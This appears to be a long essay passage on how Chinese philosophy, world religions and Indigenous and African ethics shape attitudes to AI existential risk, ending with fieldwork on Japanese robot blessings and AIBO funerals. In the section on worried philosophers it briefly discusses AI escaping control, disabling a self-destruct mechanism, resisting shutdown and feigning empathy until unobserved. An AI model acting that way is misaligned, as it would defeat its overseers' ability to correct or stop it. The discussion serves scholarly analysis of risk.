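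Song's next explanation is that Chinese culture accepts uncertainty and change. The *I Ching* treats constant change as the basic fact about the universe, Zhuangzi recommended adapting to circumstances, and Buddhists teach that everything people perceive is impermanent. She quotes Richard Wilhelm, the German missionary who translated the *I Ching*: "There is no situation without a way out."

This view of change predicts calm about many effects of AI, such as the disappearance of familiar jobs. It works less well for existential risk, because people have to survive a change to adapt to it. Song also credits Confucians with what she calls "humanistic dynamism", the habit of anticipating changes and managing them early, and someone with that habit would want to prepare for a dangerous technology before it arrived. The view of change may better explain how people react to the way warnings are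 framed. Hui says in his interview with Gardels that Chinese thinkers rarely imagine history moving towards a final goal, because there is always something beyond any end. If so, Chinese readers of the classics may find talk of a singularity or a last day strange even when they accept that the risk is real. However, some Daoist and Buddhist movements did expect the end of an age, so this can't hold for the whole tradition.

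The last explanation is self-cultivation. Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists all teach that a good society begins with individuals who examine and improve themselves. According to Song, many Chinese philosophers conclude that people "may be the crux of the problem" and can't create morally sound AI unless they become more responsible. This moves attention from the machine to its makers. But Song also says that people need to give up zero-sum competition and the pursuit of wealth, and a reader who doubts they will do so soon has reason to be alarmed. The approach could also hide the danger that a developer of perfect character might still train a system that learns the wrong goals.

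Song suggests that the teachings of Laozi and Zhuangzi help explain why Chinese philosophers seem less alarmed about AI. She quotes the classics and fairly qualifies the link with "probably" and "perhaps", but she gives no survey and no comparison that would separate their influence from other influences. She also reports a counterexample, that Confucian scholars, who ought to be among the calmest, "seem to be the most alarmed", although mainly because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family duties at the centre of Confucian ethics.

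Han Shuifa, a professor at Peking University, is hopeful about AI for reasons that don't come from the Chinese classics, which makes him a useful comparison with philosophers who argue from them. In a 2019 article, *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), Han acknowledges the risk that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity. His reason for remaining positive is strongly human-centred. He argues that people who invent and improve AI also raise their own intellectual powers, and can deliberately advance their own evolution. Han also describes the prevailing opinion he is arguing against as pessimistic and defeatist, which suggests unease about AI in China.

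Others reach hopeful or conditional conclusions without using the classics. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could live together in harmony. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, takes a Marxist view that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people apply it, which depends on the society's mode of production. A reader who accepted this view might worry about AI under capitalism but not under socialism. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces China's approach partly to the Communist Party's belief that society is unstable and that the Party must manage it to prevent chaos. Song's explanation could be true alongside these, but she would have to show that it adds something to them.

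### Philosophers who expect danger

Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the opening chapter of Song's collection, and in the chapter's title he calls the endless advance of technology a dangerous gamble. Zhao had already written a long essay on superintelligence, which the researcher Jeffrey Ding translated for his newsletter. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the Western debate.

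Zhao's near-term worries are mass unemployment, people becoming estranged from one another, AI weapons, and the choices a self-driving car must make in an accident. His long-term worry is superintelligence, which he considers an existential risk. He sets out basic conditions for safety. People would need an almost unlimited source of energy, such as extremely efficient solar power, so that they would not have to compete with machines for resources. Engineers would have to build in a kind of bomb that destroyed any AI system that tried to alter its own programming, and the world would need a new kind of politics.

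Zhao's 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, develops the far worry. According to Zhou's review, Zhao argues that today's systems are still Turing machines, computers that carry out a program and have no point of view of their own. The danger begins if a machine acquires self-consciousness and free will, because it could then rewrite its program and the rules of society to suit itself. If it also invented its own universal language, it could use that language to reinterpret and redefine every other system. Zhao calls the possible result "de-existence", in which the existence of AI ends the existence of humanity.

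Zhao takes the danger as seriously as researchers at MIRI do, but he ties it to machine self-awareness. The argument for loss of control doesn't depend on consciousness, so a government that waited for signs of self-awareness could act too late. The argument also raises problems for two of Zhao's safety conditions. A system that plans ahead would have a reason to disable a self-destruct mechanism before altering its program. Unlimited energy would remove one cause of conflict but leave others, such as people's ability to switch the system off.

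Zhao's political remedy is *tianxia*, a term from the classics meaning "all under heaven", which he uses for a world system that excludes nobody and serves the shared interests of all peoples. He has recommended it for years as an answer to international disorder, including in *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*. On AI, he thinks only such a system could control capital and political power well enough to manage technological risk, by using global authority to forbid dangerous projects.

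*The New Tianxia* (Xu, 2018) points out that tianxia traditionally meant both an ideal order of civilisation and a map of the world with China's central plains in the middle. Officials in Delhi or Hanoi might hear the second meaning when Zhao intends the first. Zhao's proposal is less foreign than the term, as Bostrom has also argued that some technologies may be too dangerous for a world without effective global governance. A Western reader could accept Zhao's reasoning and drop the term, but a government that objects to any authority above its own would reject the plan whatever it was called.

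He Huaihong, a moral philosopher at Peking University, also thinks that humanity's survival is in question, and in the title of a 2020 book he asked whether humanity still has a future. In 2018 he argued that people came to rule stronger animals because they were more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than people would threaten their position as no earlier tool had. He doubted that engineers could give machines a complete and reliable set of human values, and he preferred to limit what machines can do by keeping them to narrow, specialised tasks and away from violence as far as possible. This proposal does not depend on any particular view of heaven or nature, so people from other traditions should find it easy to adopt.

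Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University in Shanghai has engaged most closely with the technical debate. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, says that philosophers describe the danger as an existential problem, social scientists as ontological risk and natural scientists as catastrophic risk. He then assesses several scientific responses, including "scientist AI", a proposal to build systems that explain the world without acting in it, which many people find too idealistic. In a Chinese-language article from the same year, he argues that there are breaks in the development from narrow AI to general intelligence and then superintelligence, and rejects the common view that it is smooth. One such break comes when a system stops being a tool and becomes an agent.

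His book *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses* followed in 2026. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Yang argues that the greatest threat is "not malevolence but autonomous logic". Even a system that shared human values could cause civilisation to collapse by pursuing human goals without limit. This is much closer than Zhao's self-conscious machine to the argument that humans could lose control of AI. Yang thinks that technical methods such as alignment can't solve the problem alone, and he proposes adding a contract of mutual benefit between humans and superintelligence. He also imagines an ideal "Fenggu Agent", named after a traditional Chinese term that literally means "wind and bone". Zhao recommended the book, but warned that every one of its responses might fail, and hoped that time would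 "be willing to wait for humanity".

Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote the final chapter of Song's collection, on building a harmonious society of humans and AI. He doesn't expect harmony to come about by itself. In *Redefining Superalignment* (2025), Zeng and colleagues warned that a superintelligence could escape human control and cause an irreversible catastrophe. They want developers to supervise AI systems from outside and also give them self-awareness and empathy, so that the systems work out for themselves what people need. Humans and AI would then adjust their values to each other over time. The result would be hard to check, because a system that only imitated empathy would look the same until it no longer needed to keep up the imitation.

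Zhao and Yang use the classics more to describe a remedy than to identify the danger. Zhao explains the threat using Turing machines and self-consciousness, and brings in tianxia when he asks who should control it. Yang explains it by what happens when a machine pursues a goal without limit, and draws his ideal agent from Chinese tradition. This suggests that Chinese and Western philosophers could agree on a description of the risk more easily than on what to do about it.

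These are only a few writers, so their books can't show how common their views are. The Fudan centre describes Yang's book as one of the few Chinese monographs to treat superintelligence systematically, which supports Song's impression that the subject has had less attention in China. That may be changing. A Fudan report that Yang led for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 covered the risks and ethics of an age of superintelligence, and Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* warned that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe.

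### Choosing from the classics

*Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a collection of essays on AI and China, raises a more general objection. In an excerpt published by Big Think (2025), it points out that Song attributes Chinese calm about AI to philosophical schools whose early members often condemned machines. It adds that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy "can easily serve national business interests" and geopolitical ambitions.

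An official who wanted to promote AI could cite several Chinese traditions. Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mozi, defended the craftsman's inventions against the Confucian ideal of passing on what already exists. In the eleventh century the Neo-Confucian Shen Kuo saw no conflict between Confucius and technology. Buddhists were among the first people to use printing, and have since adopted smartphone rituals and robot monks. Some Daoist alchemists gave up plants and swallowed crystals and metals in the hope of making their bodies last forever. An official who wanted to stop a project could cite the gardener in the Zhuangzi, who refused to use a device for drawing water.

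The criticism also applies to the worried philosophers. Tianxia is a flattering remedy for a Chinese thinker to propose, since it makes a Chinese idea the basis of world order. Selection is not limited to people who quote ancient books. In a 2025 commentary for CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, Dong Ting argues that countries also compete to turn their own definitions of AI risk into the "scientific consensus", because the definitions affect markets and industrial advantage.

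One reply is that all living traditions involve selection. Peking University's *Is Going Back to Our Roots the Way to Face the Future?!* (2018) argues that a tradition proves its value by its vitality in the present, and that philosophers facing the future often find direction by returning to it. Its subtitle includes "community of a shared future for mankind", a Chinese foreign policy slogan, so it won't reassure readers who suspect that policy determines what is selected. The argument is still a reasonable defence of doing philosophy with old texts. Hui similarly says that he wants to reinvent the relation between qi and dao, and that nobody can simply go back to it.

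But it doesn't support the claim that the classics explain how Chinese people feel about AI. If philosophers choose passages that suit their present concerns, then those concerns came first, at least in part. A better sign of influence would be an argument from the classics that its author has something to lose by making. The Confucian objection to robots that look after the elderly may be one, because it opposes an industry that the Chinese government supports.

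## Religious and Indigenous teachings about the end of the world

Only a small part of any population read the classics that philosophers quote. Far more people learned about the fate of the world from scriptures, sermons and prophecies, many of which describe its destruction. Chinese and Islamic traditions both include the idea that a near event will end or transform the world, so apocalypse is not only a Western idea. Hindu teaching also describes the world's destruction but does not treat it as near.

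### The Hindu ages

The *Purāṇas*, Sanskrit collections of myth that took shape between about 300 and 1000 CE, describe a universe that repeatedly forms and dissolves. Time runs in cycles of four ages, or *yugas*, each shorter than the one before. With each age, people follow *dharma* (both cosmic order and human morality) less. Stunkel's summary of Hindu cosmology describes a perfect age that stands on four legs and later ages that lose them one by one.

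| Age | Length in years | Legs | State of dharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krita (or Satya) | 1,728,000 | Four | People follow it without effort |
| Treta | 1,296,000 | Three | People have to learn it |
| Dvapara | 864,000 | Two | Lust and greed spread |
| Kali | 432,000 | One | Evil is everywhere |

Tradition dates the start of the Kali Yuga to 3102 BCE, so people today are about 5,100 years into the worst age, with almost 427,000 years to go. At its end Kalki, the tenth incarnation of the god Vishnu, will arrive on a white horse with a fiery sword, and a new perfect age will begin. A thousand of these four-age cycles make a *kalpa* of 4.32 billion years, which is one day in the life of the creator god Brahma. At the end of that day the world dissolves (*pralaya*) for an equally long night.

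In *Hinduism* (2025), an entry in CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, Ankur Barua finds some imagery that Hindu and Christian end-time beliefs share, including Kalki. But he doesn't find the fervour of groups such as the sixteenth-century Anabaptists, or the belief that an oppressed elect can bring in the new age by its own efforts. The timetable may be part of the reason, since it is hard to feel urgency when the end of the present age is 427,000 years away. The Brahma Kumaris, however, a modern movement that began in Sindh in the 1930s, shortened the whole cycle to 5,000 years and teach that the destruction is close.

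A Hindu who accepts the traditional cosmology should have no trouble with the idea that the world will be destroyed. The claim that this could happen by 2050, and that nothing would follow, would be less familiar.

### The decline of the Buddha's teaching

Bretfeld (2025) explains in *Anāgatavaṃsa (Deśanā)* that Buddhist writers mostly told history as a story of decline. In their accounts, human morality falls and rises over immense periods, and at the next low point a worldwide outbreak of violence will leave only a few survivors. Their descendants will slowly recover, and in the distant future Maitreya, the next Buddha, will teach.

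Buddhists combined this with a separate prediction that people would forget the present Buddha's teaching. In the tradition of Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, the teaching disappears in five stages over 5,000 years. The *Anāgatavaṃsa*, a "chronicle of the future" from before the fourteenth century, describes how monks stop attaining insight and later stop keeping the rules. A king offers a thousand coins and an elephant to anyone who knows four lines of the Buddha's words, but nobody can claim them. The last monks tie on a scrap of yellow cloth and take up farming or trade.

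The East Asian version is the doctrine of *mofa* (*mappō* in Japanese), the "final dharma", where dharma means the Buddha's teaching. Nattier (1991), in *Once Upon a Future Time*, compared the timetables in texts from across Asia. In the oldest, the teaching lasts 500 years. Buddhists extended this to 1,000 years after the first 500 had passed, and once the 1,000 had passed too, they could no longer agree on a figure. Chinese Buddhists then divided the teaching's history into three periods, the last lasting 10,000 years. Nattier found no Indian text with that figure and no Indian term that *mofa* translates. A reviewer in *The Eastern Buddhist* accepted much of this but thought she had exaggerated the contrast with India, since Indian texts also describe a later time when the teaching would be destroyed.

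Mofa, the Buddhist age of the Dharma's decline, was said to last ten thousand years, a traditional Chinese way of expressing something close to eternity. It was therefore more a long bad period to live through than an approaching end, and Buddhists developed practices for it. In Japan, where many believed mofa had begun in 1052, the Pure Land schools taught that people could no longer reach enlightenment by their own efforts and should rely on the Buddha Amida.

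Nattier also studied a prophecy about the Indian city of Kauśāmbī. In it, foreign kings invade and are defeated, and a pious Buddhist king invites all the monks to a feast, where they quarrel and kill the last enlightened monk. Buddhism's own members destroy it at a time of prosperity. A writer for Buddhistdoor, a Buddhist news site, compares this story with the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists use to show how close they think humanity is to catastrophe, and treats both as warnings about man-made disaster. A Buddhist can evidently treat a prophecy of decline as a reason for vigilance.

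### Saviours and rebellions in China

Canonical scriptures place Maitreya's arrival in an era of peace, but *Waiting for Darkness* (Hughes, 2014) identifies unofficial scriptures that moved it to a time of chaos and destruction. *Millenarianism* (Shek, 2005) reports that from the fifth century onwards, many Chinese believers thought he was about to come.

Daoists had a saviour called Li Hong, a form of the deified Laozi. An early fifth-century scripture predicted that floods thousands of feet high and every kind of epidemic would strike in a year that people generally took to be 392. Li Hong would rescue his followers and destroy everyone else. Afterwards one sowing would yield nine crops, and people would live for three thousand years. Several rebel leaders claimed to be Li Hong.

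Zürcher (1982), in *Prince Moonlight*, traced how a minor Buddhist character became a saviour. Campa (2024), in *State-Sponsored Maitreya Cult and the Shouluo Biqiu Jing*, summarises the early texts, in which Prince Moonlight is a boy who tries to stop his father from harming the Buddha. Later writers gave him many of Maitreya's attributes and had him return to China at the end of time. Both rebels and rulers used such saviours. In 515 a preacher named Faqing promised his followers a higher spiritual rank for each man they killed. They announced that a new Buddha had come and destroyed temples until the army crushed them. In 583 the first Sui emperor had a translator add to a scripture a prediction that Prince Moonlight would return as king of "Great Sui".

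These beliefs later merged with Manichaeism, a Persian religion of light and darkness, in the groups that officials called the White Lotus. Their members expected floods, epidemics and earthquakes to separate the saved from the doomed before a third and final age. The best-known rebellion began in 1850 under Hong Xiuquan, who had failed the civil service examinations, read some Christian literature and declared himself the younger brother of Jesus. His Taiping Heavenly Kingdom captured Nanjing in 1853, and at least 20 million people died before the imperial armies defeated it in 1864. The Taiping took their ideas partly from the Bible, but their name, "highest peace", had been the ideal of the Yellow Turban rebels in 184.

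This was not only a religion of the poor and rebellious. Goossaert (2018) studied Daoist texts of the Qing period (1644–1912) in which all or most of humanity perishes at the end of a kalpa. He argues that the texts kept the apocalyptic vision but removed its politics by making the saviour a routine figure.

The Li Hong scripture predates the first recorded Christian mission to China by about two centuries, so Christianity is unlikely to be its source. Yuk Hui's remark that Chinese thinkers rarely imagine history moving towards a final goal may be true of philosophers, but it leaves out many other people.

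This history suggests a different reason why a Chinese official might dislike apocalyptic talk about AI. Emperors persecuted such sects because predicting a new age implied that the current government would end. In December 2012 the police detained hundreds of members of a Christian-derived group, the Church of Almighty God, for spreading rumours of doomsday. An official may distrust predictions of the end because the state has dealt with them before. Whether this affects AI policy is a guess, but if it does, officials would be objecting more to a warning's tone than to its content.

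### The Dajjal and other powerful beings

Islam, like Christianity, teaches that the world will end. The *hadith*, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, describe the Dajjal, a one-eyed deceiver who will appear before the end. He will perform marvels, claim to be God and win a vast following before Jesus returns and kills him. According to one hadith, humanity will face no greater trial than the Dajjal between the creation of Adam and the last hour. Many Muslims ask God in their daily prayers to protect them from him.

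Some Muslims have connected the Dajjal, the one-eyed deceiver, with machines. In *The Road to Mecca* (1954), the writer Muhammad Asad interpreted him as modern technical civilisation, which he thought could see material progress but was blind to the spirit. This reading would be easy to extend to AI, but well-documented cases of Islamic scholars who identify AI with the Dajjal are hard to find. Someone who did would have a strong reason to fear AI, but chiefly as a deceiver and a false god, so they might worry more about fake videos and people who worship chatbots than about a system that its operators can't switch off.

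*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) uses the Dajjal to support the opposite conclusion. Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that ethical values develop through encounters between cultures. In support, he says that in many traditions powerful beings arrive, live among humans and later withdraw "without posing existential danger". His other examples are Confucian harmony, Indigenous and African spirits, and the dinosaurs.

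The Dajjal is a poor example because believers are taught to dread him. Islamic teaching does assure them that God controls the outcome, and Christians have the same assurance about the Antichrist. The extinction of the dinosaurs shows that a powerful form of life can disappear, which offers little reassurance to humans, now the most powerful species.

Hindu mythology also includes a story that parallels the fear of losing control of AI. The god Shiva grants the demon Bhasmasura the power to burn anyone to ash by touching their head, and the demon immediately tries to use it on Shiva. Shiva flees, and escapes only because Vishnu tricks the demon into touching his own head.

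Younas is more convincing about spirits that people bind to themselves through mutual obligations, since many societies do have practices for living alongside powers they can't command. These practices assume that the other party can recognise an obligation, and a Buddhist might doubt that AI can. Cheng (2026), in *Reconsidering Intelligence*, argues from Buddhist thought that a machine constrained by programmed instructions remains an object, not a living subject with consciousness, even if it recites the Buddha's words. On that view, stories about how to receive a powerful guest may be the wrong ones to consult about AI.

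Younas adds that he doesn't want to dismiss legitimate risks. His more modest point, that a powerful newcomer is not automatically a catastrophe, is correct, but the technical argument for loss of control doesn't depend on assuming otherwise.

### If worlds begin again

Cyclical time could still weaken the case for preventing an AI catastrophe in another way. Some philosophers measure an existential risk by multiplying its probability by the value that would be permanently lost, most of it in future lives. If other worlds will follow this one, the loss may not be permanent. A simple formula separates the parts:

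expected loss = *p* × (*N* + (1 − *r*) × *F*)

Here *p* is the probability of extinction, *N* is the number of people alive, *F* is the number who would be born later if extinction didn't happen, and *r* is the share of the loss of those future lives that new worlds make up for. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, a trillion more would follow, each life counts equally, and a treaty lowers *p* by one percentage point.

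| Assumption | *r* | Expected lives the treaty saves |
|---|---|---|
| This world is the only one | 0 | 10.08 billion |
| Later worlds replace 99 per cent of the loss | 0.99 | 180 million |
| Later worlds replace all of it | 1 | 80 million |

Full replacement makes the treaty about 126 times less valuable, so a believer in endless worlds could reasonably reject the claim that preventing extinction matters more than everything else. But the remaining 80 million lives are all those of people alive now, and roughly equal the death toll of the Second World War. Any government that would sign a treaty to avoid such a war has a reason to sign this one.

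The Hindu scheme also does not support the assumption that a new world would fully replace the lost one. The ages follow a fixed timetable, so the next perfect age would come at the same time whether or not people died out early, and its arrival would not make up for their extinction. Extinction this century would leave almost 427,000 years of the Kali Yuga without human beings. At 100 million births a year, which is fewer than today, about 43 trillion people would never be born, far more than the trillion in the example.

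Hindus and Buddhists can believe that worlds follow one another forever and still regard the loss of one as harmful. The argument that total value is then infinite, so no single loss can reduce it, would also make a murder or a famine harmless, which they plainly don't accept. According to Barua's CDAMM entry, the cycles are also not exact repetitions, because people who achieve liberation never return. Hindu writers also stress that human birth is extremely rare and that nobody should waste it.

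A religious timetable can also affect the probability. A believer who is sure that some people will survive until Kalki or Maitreya comes may set *p* at zero, and then the value at stake will not matter, however large it is. Christians who believe that God's plan requires humanity can reach the same result, so this obstacle isn't limited to cyclical views of time.

### Whether extinction would be bad

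Classical Confucian and Buddhist teachings imply views on human extinction, although their writers did not debate it as modern philosophers do. Mencius, the Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, considered having no descendants the worst failure of duty to one's parents. On this view, extinction would be bad even without counting the happiness of the trillions of people who might otherwise be born, because it would leave every family without descendants and nobody to honour the ancestors.

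Buddhism gives reasons to oppose human extinction, even though it teaches that life involves suffering and that birth leads to more of it. Most Buddhists believe that those who die are reborn, possibly as animals or in other worlds, so killing every human being would not free anyone from suffering. It would also end the form of life in which people can best work towards liberation, and it would break the first precept, which forbids killing.

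African philosophers often count the dead and the unborn as members of the community. Behrens describes a sense of family that connects past, present and future generations. On that view, extinction would destroy a relationship that the living are already part of. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues cite Behrens's work in an article on AI discussed below.

All these arguments support prevention, and because they are based on duties and relationships, they do not rely on the arithmetic that many people find strange in Western discussions of existential risk.

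### Ends that have already happened

The Aztecs taught that jaguars, wind, fiery rain and a flood had destroyed four earlier worlds, and that earthquakes would end the present one. Other prophecies came from peoples whose societies were already collapsing. In 1856 and 1857, as disease killed their herds and the British took their land, many Xhosa in southern Africa followed the teenage prophet Nongqawuse, who promised that the dead would rise if people slaughtered their cattle. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and tens of thousands of people starved. In 1889 the Paiute prophet Wovoka taught that the dead would return and the earth would be renewed, and his Ghost Dance spread across the western United States. Both movements probably borrowed from Christianity, so they are weak evidence of what people believed before colonisation.

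Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues in a 2018 article on climate change and science fiction that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Settlers took their land, moved them by force and destroyed the plants and animals they depended on. Writers who dread a coming collapse often overlook this, or cast Indigenous people as victims whom others must save. In later work, Whyte warns that people who declare an unprecedented emergency tend to excuse harm done in responding to it, and to use the emergency as a reason to act without consent and trust, which take time to build.

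Whyte is writing about climate change, but his objection also applies to AI. An agreement on AI risk could lead governments to build data centres or mines on Indigenous land in the name of safety, and they might not ask permission if they believed they were saving the world. His argument is also a reason for an assessment to cover disasters that end one people's way of life but leave everyone else comfortable.

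Having survived one collapse does not make a wider catastrophe less likely, or ensure that a people will survive it. The history of colonization could even increase concern about AI. After 1492 the societies of the Americas met Europeans with better weapons, new diseases and their own aims, and by some estimates nine in ten of the people in those societies died. Their descendants have little reason to assume that a more powerful newcomer, such as advanced AI, will be harmless.

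### Obligations to people alive now

Some African philosophers approach AI through *ubuntu*, a southern African ethic often summarised as "a person is a person through other persons". *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, a 2026 review, reports that scholars value ubuntu as a framework for AI because it emphasises relationships, shared well-being and mutual responsibility. But *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns against treating ubuntu as Africa's only contribution to ethics, and points to thinkers who write about movement, encounters and uncertain futures.

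The best-known argument that existential risk gets too much attention draws partly on Ubuntu. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, begin with a Buddhist tale about a hare. When a fruit falls on its head, the hare decides that the earth is breaking up and starts a stampede, but a lion calms the animals before they run into the sea. They think that talk of existential risk similarly distracts people from harms such as biased algorithms, false information and the loss of creative work. The companies that warn of existential risk also have a financial interest in AI. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found African and South American countries unrepresented.

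Their main philosophical objection is to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. They say it rests on a characteristically Western utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being impartially. They describe ubuntu as a "family first" ethic that allows some partiality towards people alive now, and they argue that AI would not wrong people by preventing them from ever existing.

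That last argument removes *F* from the formula but leaves *N* unchanged. A catastrophe this century would kill people who do exist, including the families that a family-first ethic prioritizes. Someone may therefore reject longtermism because of Ubuntu and still want to prevent an AI disaster. Because Ubuntu hesitates to sacrifice one member for the many, it would also object to a safety policy that left poor countries to carry the burden.

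Jecker and colleagues ask readers to take the risk from AI seriously alongside other concerns. They argue that a society would be inconsistent if it halted AI development while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. But it could become consistent by doing more about those dangers as well as AI. In the original version of their tale, the lion does more than tell the animals to stay calm. He asks each group where it heard the news, finds the hare and goes with it to look under the tree. The lesson of the story is to check a warning, which for AI means testing what the systems do.

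Two replies in the same journal are mainly about how much weight future people should have. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, largely agrees with Jecker and colleagues, and objects that longtermists let abstract benefits to an unlimited number of future people outweigh concrete harms to people today. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, also warn that extreme longtermism could justify neglecting or even harming people now, but they call for a "multigenerational bioethics" in their subtitle. A government that gave future people no weight would still have to estimate how likely AI is to kill its present citizens, and neither utilitarianism nor ubuntu provides that estimate.

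## Fieldwork: how people in Japan and India treat machines

Religions also teach people which things have spirits, and this may affect how they treat machines. Many anthropologists who study this have gone to Japan. For half a century, Japanese and foreign writers have claimed that the country's religions make its people unusually comfortable with robots. Their theory, called *techno-animism*, is that people treat machines as having spirit or life because they grew up in an animist tradition, in which people believe there are spirits throughout nature.

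### The case for techno-animism

The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), traces the idea to a speech that the ethnologist Tadao Umesao gave to industrial designers in Kyoto in 1973. Umesao said that as cities replaced the countryside, the gods were moving into buildings, machines and tools. His evidence was that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and placed rice cakes in front of their telephones and televisions. Another Japanese anthropologist, Takuji Okuno, was using the word "techno-animism" by 1983.

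The American anthropologist Anne Allison brought the term to international readers in *Millennial Monsters* (2006), her book on Japanese toys and popular culture. She argued that Japan has an "animist unconscious", shaped partly by folklore and religion, which makes people readily accept stories and products in which spirits, robots and animals live together. She argued that capitalism also plays a large part, because companies sell goods that seem alive and that lonely or stressed people find healing.

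In *Techno-animism in Japan*, Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok (2013) start from Shinto, in which *kami* (sacred spirits) can inhabit mountains, trees and, on some accounts, manufactured things. A cosmogram is a physical object that shows how a society thinks the universe fits together, as the layout of a cathedral might. Jensen and Blok use the idea of "Shinto cosmograms" to question the European habit of dividing the world into people who act and things that don't. In their view, robots and other non-humans help to make social life possible. They are proposing a way of thinking, which could be useful even if few Japanese people believed that machines had souls.

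Popular writers make the simpler claim that people who see spirits everywhere will find it easier to live with robots. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, made it in a 2018 essay for *Wired*, which Green Shinto's *Robot animism* (2019) reprints in part. Ito quotes Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created the robot boy Astro Boy, as saying that the Japanese don't set humans above the world around them, and that robots therefore met "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance". Ito mainly credits Shinto, which he wrongly calls Japan's official religion, but he introduces Tezuka's remark as being about Buddhism. In Tezuka's own comics, though, the scientist who builds Astro Boy sells him to a circus, and humans often discriminate against robots.

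Advocates find more careful support in Masahiro Mori, a roboticist and practising Buddhist. In *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), Mori reasons that if all things have buddha-nature, machines must have it too. He admits that he can't remember putting any into a robot, but answers that buddha-nature is the law that moves everything, not a component. He adds that control runs both ways, since a driver can control a car only by making the movements it requires.

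This doctrine does not imply that machines are safe. Mori finds the same buddha-nature in a flood that sweeps away houses and in Devadatta, the cousin who tried to kill the Buddha. His 1970 essay, which Borody (2013) discusses in the context of Japanese culture, describes the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Someone could agree with Mori about buddha-nature and still find a particular robot repellent or dangerous.

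### Blessings for factory robots

In the early 1980s, many Japanese factories held ceremonies for new robots. The blog New Savanna (2022) quotes a guest's account of one, taken from a book by the writer Frederik Schodt. Two Shinto priests blessed a pair of robots hung with garlands, the general manager asked the staff to welcome their "new fellow workers", and everybody clapped as the machines started up. Workers often named robots after pop singers. According to MIGA's *The Meaning of Robots* (2014), a commentary from Meiji University, people in Japan at the time explained this by saying that Westerners thought of themselves as rulers of creation and couldn't accept robots as equals, whereas the Japanese already shared the world with non-humans.

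But some people resisted robots. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan debates robot promise of a 'brave new world'* (1982) reported that union leaders wanted consultation before companies installed more machines. Tetsuo Ihara, a professor who had studied the issue, called robots a serious threat to employment and proposed taxing each one to pay for the insurance and pensions of the workers it replaced. Kureha points out that lifetime employment may have done more than animism to keep workers calm, because those who expected to keep their jobs had less to fear from robots.

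Factories also dropped the ceremonies once robots were numerous and no longer exotic, Robert Geraci reported in 2006, although he had himself attributed Japanese acceptance of robots to Shinto. If the ceremonies had come from a belief that all things contain spirits, factories should have kept blessing new robots.

### Funerals for robot dogs

The best-documented case is the memorial service for AIBO, a robot dog that Sony launched in 1999. Sony discontinued AIBO in 2006 and later closed its repair "clinic" because spare parts had run out by 2014, according to *Japan's Robots* on nippon.com. A former Sony employee, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, had set up a repair company called A-FUN, but it could get genuine parts only from other AIBOs. Some owners thought of their broken robots as family and found it hard to give them up. Norimatsu had heard a Buddhist priest, Bungen Ōi, on the radio, and asked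 him to hold services for the robots before the company took them apart.

In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (2021), the anthropologists Daniel White and Hirofumi Katsuno describe the sixth service, which White attended at Ōi's rural temple in April 2018. The organisers had lined up 109 AIBOs on a three-tiered altar, in front of about fifty people. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits, then walked along the row waving prayer beads to free them from their bodies. He read a prayer of his own and talked about what robots can teach people about life. A small humanoid robot, Palro, recited the closing sutra, assisted by two robot dogs. A-FUN's employees, who outnumbered the owners, then packed the AIBOs into boxes and sent them to the workshop as "organ donors".

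Japanese temples have long held services of this kind, called *kuyō*, for worn-out sewing needles and for dolls. Ōi insisted that his service was different from any other priest's. A month after an early service, ISPR's *Japanese owners hold funerals for ‘dead’ robot dogs* (2015), a news report on a research society's site, quoted him as saying that the robots' souls could pass from their bodies. He also said he was "thrilled over the interesting mismatch" between new technology and an old rite, which suggests that he didn't see a robot's funeral as the natural consequence of an ancient belief.

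His prayer is just as hard to classify. In it he says that animate and inanimate things don't really differ, and that people see a difference only because they observe poorly. But he also asks for the mourners' feeling to reach "the spirit seemingly within the machine", using a Japanese phrase that leaves open whether there is one. Ōi told the anthropologists that his teachers had taught him that mountains, rivers and trees have buddha-nature, but that he hadn't understood this until he felt it with AIBO. So the robot led him to understand the doctrine, while techno-animism predicts the reverse order. White and Katsuno say that he also understood AIBO as a simulation of life.

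Others gave equally mixed answers. Ukai, a priest who had attended the services, said he believed that objects such as robots, cars and needles have spirits. Matsunaga, a technology consultant and early buyer of companion robots, agreed, but said he thought so "because I want to think so". At Kōdaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, monks use an android of Kannon, a Buddhist figure of compassion, to preach on the Heart Sutra. The monks joked to White and Katsuno that nobody could teach non-attachment better than a robot with no attachment to its body.

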